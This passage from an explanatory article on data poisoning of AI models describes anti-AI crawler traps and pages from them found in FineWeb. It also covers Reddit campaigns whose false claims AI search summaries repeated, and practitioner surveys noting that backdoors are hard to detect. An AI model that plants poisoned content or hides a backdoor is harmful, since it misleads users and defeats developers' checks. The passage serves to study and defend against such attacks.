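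Checking the content is harder. Six language models that looked for errors in the documents agreed with human judges only weakly to moderately. A model developer can also exclude addresses that campaigners have announced publicly, whatever their pages contain. This would have excluded three of the sources the researchers found in the archive, including Poison Fountain and the Nepenthes maze, because community members had disclosed their addresses on Reddit. But 88.5% of the distinct documents the researchers found came from two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another crawler trap, and none of the Reddit posts they collected disclosed those sites. Excluding announced addresses also doesn't protect against attackers who keep theirs secret.

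The researchers also scanned over 443 million documents in FineWeb itself, a released training set with pages up to June 2025, which is too early to include Poison Fountain. They found one page from the Nepenthes maze. This shows that text from an anti-AI tool can get into training data, but the page is nonsense from a tool built to slow crawlers down, and a single page is unlikely to affect a model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this material, so they have no evidence that either tool has changed a model.

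Poisoning is also a small part of organised opposition to AI. In the studied Reddit communities devoted to arguments about AI, only 4.6% of the actions that people discussed or reported involved data poisoning. Cloaking pictures before posting them, which is similar to making unlearnable examples, was far more common. Poison Fountain's developer had written more than half of the posts in its Reddit group.

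Another Reddit group had more visible success. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls it r/poison and gives it 46,000 followers, though Reddit's statement in the same article names it r/poisonai. Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after being bitten by the vice president, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim for a time. Reddit took no action against the group, saying it was "clearly satire".

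The timing suggests that DuckDuckGo's search tool retrieved the claim, although AdNews describes it as something the language model absorbed. Dellinger (2026) explains in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* that the tool uses models from other companies and combines information from several sources. Dellinger's article appeared on 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death. A developer is very unlikely to have collected the posts, trained a model on them and released it to DuckDuckGo in that time.

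An even faster case appears in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, which quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship for technology reporters and put it on a personal website. Google's Gemini app repeated the claim in less than 24 hours. Again, the app most likely looked up the page when somebody asked, so the headline's reference to training data is misleading. Correcting or removing the page should fix such an answer fairly soon, whereas a model that has learned a falsehood keeps it until someone retrains it.

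### What practitioners report

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack on machine learning would harm them most. Poisoning was the most common answer, but this shows what staff feared, and they may never have encountered it. At 25 of the 28 organisations, staff felt that they lacked the right tools to secure their systems.

Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners which attacks they had experienced and which worried them. They later surveyed 271 practitioners about the access outsiders have to real systems. They concluded that the attacks in the research literature could occur in practice, but that researchers often assume attackers have more information than real attackers would have.

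Neither kind of survey can give a reliable rate of poisoning. People who agree to answer questions about security may know more about it than their colleagues, or work for more careful companies. Respondents can also report only the attacks somebody noticed, and a backdoor is easy to miss because it leaves accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged. Suppose 14 of 139 respondents work with a poisoned model and one poisoning in ten is noticed. Even if everyone answered honestly, only one or two of the 14 would report an attack.

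Public incidents have the opposite bias, towards attacks that people want others to notice. The members of r/poisonai had reason to publicise the rabies story. A criminal with a working backdoor would keep it secret, and a company that found one might do the same. Better records would help with some of this. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could trace one page from a maze to a finished training set because both Common Crawl and FineWeb are public and record when a crawler fetched each page. A developer who keeps the address, date and hash of every training document could run the same search privately whenever a new campaign becomes known.
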